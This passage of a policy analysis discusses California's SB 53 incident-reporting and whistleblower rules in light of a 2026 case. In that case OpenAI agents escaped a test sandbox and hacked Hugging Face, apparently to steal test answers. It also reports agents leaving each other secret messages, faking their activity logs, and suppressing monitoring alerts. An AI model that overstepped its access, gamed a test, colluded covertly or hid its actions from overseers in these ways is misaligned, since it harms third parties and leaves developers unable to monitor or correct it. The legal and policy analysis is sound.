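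A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the developer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This part of the law does not list Cal OES as a recipient, so a covered employee who used its public portal to warn of a danger that involved no violation of law might not be protected.

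Other employees have some protection under an older California law if they report a violation to a government agency. LawAI concludes that a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident counts as such a violation. An engineer outside the covered group who reports a lawful but dangerous practice does not have the same protection.

Critics argue that the covered group is too small. Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's staff noted that the September amendments had removed contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors without protection. LawAI thinks the definition could cover either only some members of a company's safety team or a substantial share of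 all its employees, and that courts may have to decide which. Employees who are unsure whether they are covered may choose not to report.

Critics also think the threshold for a catastrophic risk is too high. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a danger would cause. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws is wrong to list SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Even so, it is hard to judge in advance whether a new kind of failure could hurt more than 50 people.

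Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the limits to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He also said developers had legitimate concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". But SB 53 protects disclosures to public authorities and people inside the company, not to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the Public Records Act, so protecting more employees and contractors on the same terms would add little risk of publicity.

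## Did the rule catch the AI incidents of 2026, and how might it change?

SB 53's reporting rule had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data sets. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. The public learned of it because both companies chose to disclose it.

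### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was a more capable model that it had not released. Both ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools and pursue a goal with little human direction. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it kept the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

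*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an August hearing, cites a press count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its models as the source. The intruders accessed five customer data sets, according to a Hugging Face statement reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There are no reports of injury.

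Anthropic later disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems, after an outside contractor mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

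### What Cal OES told the Assembly

Two Assembly committees held a hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, who leads the Cal OES division that runs the reporting portal, told them that the state knew of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary disclosure, not through a legal duty to report.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. In the transcript published by CalMatters, Snow gave no number. He said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

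Cal OES does not appear to have published any figure for reports from developers or the public since then. Snow also said the agency "can receive" large developers' summaries of internal-use risks, but did not say whether it had received any.

Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She offered no evidence of a violation, but her doubt is reasonable. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had nothing to report or failed to report an incident.

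Her description of the law was less accurate. She said that a loss of control would count only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but one minor injury is enough. More importantly, neither she nor Snow mentioned deception when they discussed the threshold, and the background paper left it out of its summary of the law. Deception is the only category that does not require harm, so no other category could plausibly have applied to OpenAI.

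The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled a separate hearing to review SB 53's outcomes on 27 October.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out, as Arnold and Llerena did in July. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes an injury. The same is true of an incident involving model weights, and no one was injured. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophe.

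The deception category is harder. Arnold and Llerena thought that several of its conditions were arguably met, but they were writing before anyone had published a detailed investigation. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published findings from an inquiry it had conducted with Redwood Research, another AI research organisation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This changes the analysis:

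| Condition | Evidence in July | Evidence after METR's findings |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques | Unclear, because nobody had said whether the agents hid what they were doing | Strong |
| It used them against its developer | Arguable | Fairly strong, if the agents faked logs that OpenAI relied on |
| The deception served to subvert controls or monitoring | Weak, because the agents could have bypassed the controls without deceiving anyone | Fairly strong, depending on why they faked the logs |
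| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Fairly strong, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability | Same |
| The manner of the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk | Weak | Disputable |

The answer probably depends on the last condition. Arnold and Llerena argued that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat, and that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the test conditions did not represent how the company normally deploys its models, which is also evidence against a large increase in risk.

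But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both on a small scale. Faked logs make such an attack harder to notice and stop, so the deception arguably added to the danger. After METR's findings, the case for reporting looks at least as strong as the case against it.

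Snow testified before those findings came out. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it leaves open whether the faked logs made this incident reportable. If OpenAI did not discover the faked logs until the investigation, its 15 days to report the deception would have started then, not in July.

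SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it. If the agents in OpenAI's test had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control. Some press coverage wrongly described the exception as broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also described the rule as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

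Anthropic's three cases are further from the threshold. Its cyber policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that the models had used internet access they already had, and nothing in her account suggests that they deceived Anthropic. She also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If it also fell outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, Anthropic would not have had to report that case even if somebody had died.

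A later OpenAI disclosure may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face intrusion. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. It is not public whether OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES.

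### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because the bill had several triggers. His claim is plausible, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending his first bill.

Two of SB 1047's four kinds of AI safety incident match the facts well: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither required an injury or any deception. But the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty cyberattack. OpenAI could have argued, as under SB 53, that a limited intrusion is little evidence that a disaster is more likely. That argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, because a regulator could have cited the whole attack as evidence of added risk, not just the manner of the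 deception. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered the intrusion.

The bill would have made little difference to when the state heard about the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI first had enough evidence on 21 July, the day it disclosed the attack publicly, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 July. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow testified that the company had seen similar misbehaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack. If any of those episodes met the "demonstrably" test, the Attorney General might have heard about the problem before Hugging Face was attacked.

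SB 53 might have covered the intrusion if the Legislature had passed the July 2025 text, which made a loss of control reportable even if it damaged only property. That would have depended on whether Hugging Face's losses counted as property damage. The Legislature later narrowed the loss-of-control category, but an undated California State Senate press release from Wiener's office still described the law as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury. Anyone who relied on that summary would have expected OpenAI to file a report.

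### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This shows a weakness in any deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of an incident, because a developer that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

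The public channel is meant to help with this, but it would have done little here. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it and could have told Cal OES. However, the event did not clearly meet the definition of a critical safety incident, the agency did not have to read the report, and Hugging Face reached far more people by publishing what it knew.

However, outsiders do not always notice incidents. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own logs, and then notified the affected organisations. A reporting system that relied on victims could easily have missed these cases, so developers' logs complement victims' reports. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a similar problem. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search unless the agency had warned other developers.

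Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more useful than anything the state received under SB 53. She was probably right about the level of detail, but voluntary disclosure depends on what a company is willing to reveal. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity it had detected in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

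### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint's cover page cites two general laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a Civil Code provision on public nuisances, which interfere with rights a community shares. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers many kinds of unlawful practice.

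Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and kept testing models it knew were dangerous. He wants court orders to change its practices, repayment of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but he would have to prove that OpenAI had broken one of that law's specific rules. The general laws let him challenge the conduct that led to the attack, whether or not OpenAI had to report it.

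OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The number of incidents is the complaint's most useful figure for judging SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta got the larger number through an investigation he announced in September, after the attack had become national news. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even a formal investigation may not produce a full account quickly.

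### Reporting before harm occurs

Arnold and Llerena's main proposal is to require reports before anyone gets hurt. Developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. They would also have to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. A developer would no longer have to decide whether its model had been deceptive in order to know whether to report.

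This could overwhelm Cal OES with trivial reports. If other large developers have figures close to 80, the agency might receive several hundred reports, which a small specialist team could probably handle if most were brief. The total would grow as companies run more agents, though, and it would depend heavily on how the law defined a loss of control. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports.

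A broader duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Anthropic's log search would have created three new legal obligations under such a rule. Arnold and Llerena suggest that anonymous, aggregated reporting could avoid punishing companies for what they find. A minimum standard for monitoring would address the problem more directly, but it would require much more of developers than a duty to report.

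"Unexpected" is also a vague word to put in a law that carries large fines. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system. Nobody would have to decide what the model intended, and the rule would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases, provided the law also applied to models below the frontier threshold. The law would need a separate trigger for attacks that stay inside the company. Bonta alleges one such attack, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

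Guru asked whether the computing threshold for a frontier model is too high, since less capable models are now also doing dangerous things. A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also smaller developers whose models may pose little risk.

### Fuller reports and the power to update the rule

A broader trigger would achieve little if developers could still report an incident in a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to find out how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, and what the developer will change before it resumes testing. The answers would help officials judge whether an incident was a one-off mistake or a sign of worse to come.

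Developers can fairly object that they do not know all this within 15 days. Lindsay said that OpenAI and its advisers were working through billions of agent actions, and the company published its full report on 26 August, five weeks after identifying its models as the source. The two-stage report that Arnold and Llerena suggest would deal with this objection, provided the follow-up was compulsory.

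Arnold and Llerena would also give an agency limited power to revise the reporting criteria by regulation. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. But only the Legislature can change the list of incidents. The trade groups that opposed rulemaking in 2025 argued that elected lawmakers should decide whom the law covers, and they could say the same about what companies must report. The delay in 2026 is a good argument for giving an agency this power, because the list will still be the same six months after the July attack unless lawmakers act almost immediately in January. If the agency could only clarify terms and add closely related events, with notice before any change took effect, the Legislature would still make the main choices.

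Some of the information might be more useful to federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, because those assessments may contain the earliest evidence of a dangerous new ability. Wider sharing increases the risk of leaks, so they propose combining it with clear confidentiality rules.

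### Proposals from OpenAI, Carnegie and the state

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Lindsay told the Assembly that the company supports a legal duty to report serious safety incidents. That support would make an amendment easier to pass, but it does not settle which incidents are serious enough to report, which was the main disagreement in 2025.

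In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, Singer and his co-authors wrote that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more consequential, but they also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. This warning applies more to detailed technical standards than to incident reporting, which produces the evidence lawmakers would need to correct a mistake.

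The state published its own recommendations on 18 November, in a Government Operations Agency report prepared in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the press release announcing the report, lists expanded incident reporting among the proposals. It does not specify which events the state would add, how quickly developers would have to report them or whether reports would contain more detail.

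The other recommendations are much more demanding. They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, the authority to order an emergency shutdown, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Expanded reporting would support several of these, since officials need to know about an emergency before they can order a shutdown. But if lawmakers put all the recommendations in one bill, a fight over the shutdown power could delay the reporting changes, which cost less and are less controversial.

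Some members of Congress would rather leave AI regulation to the federal government. Ro Khanna, one of the eight California representatives who urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret it and that federal regulation would be better. A national rule would save developers from having to follow several state laws, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when he spoke in September. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

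As of late November, no amendment to SB 53's incident rule or federal law overriding it appears to have passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
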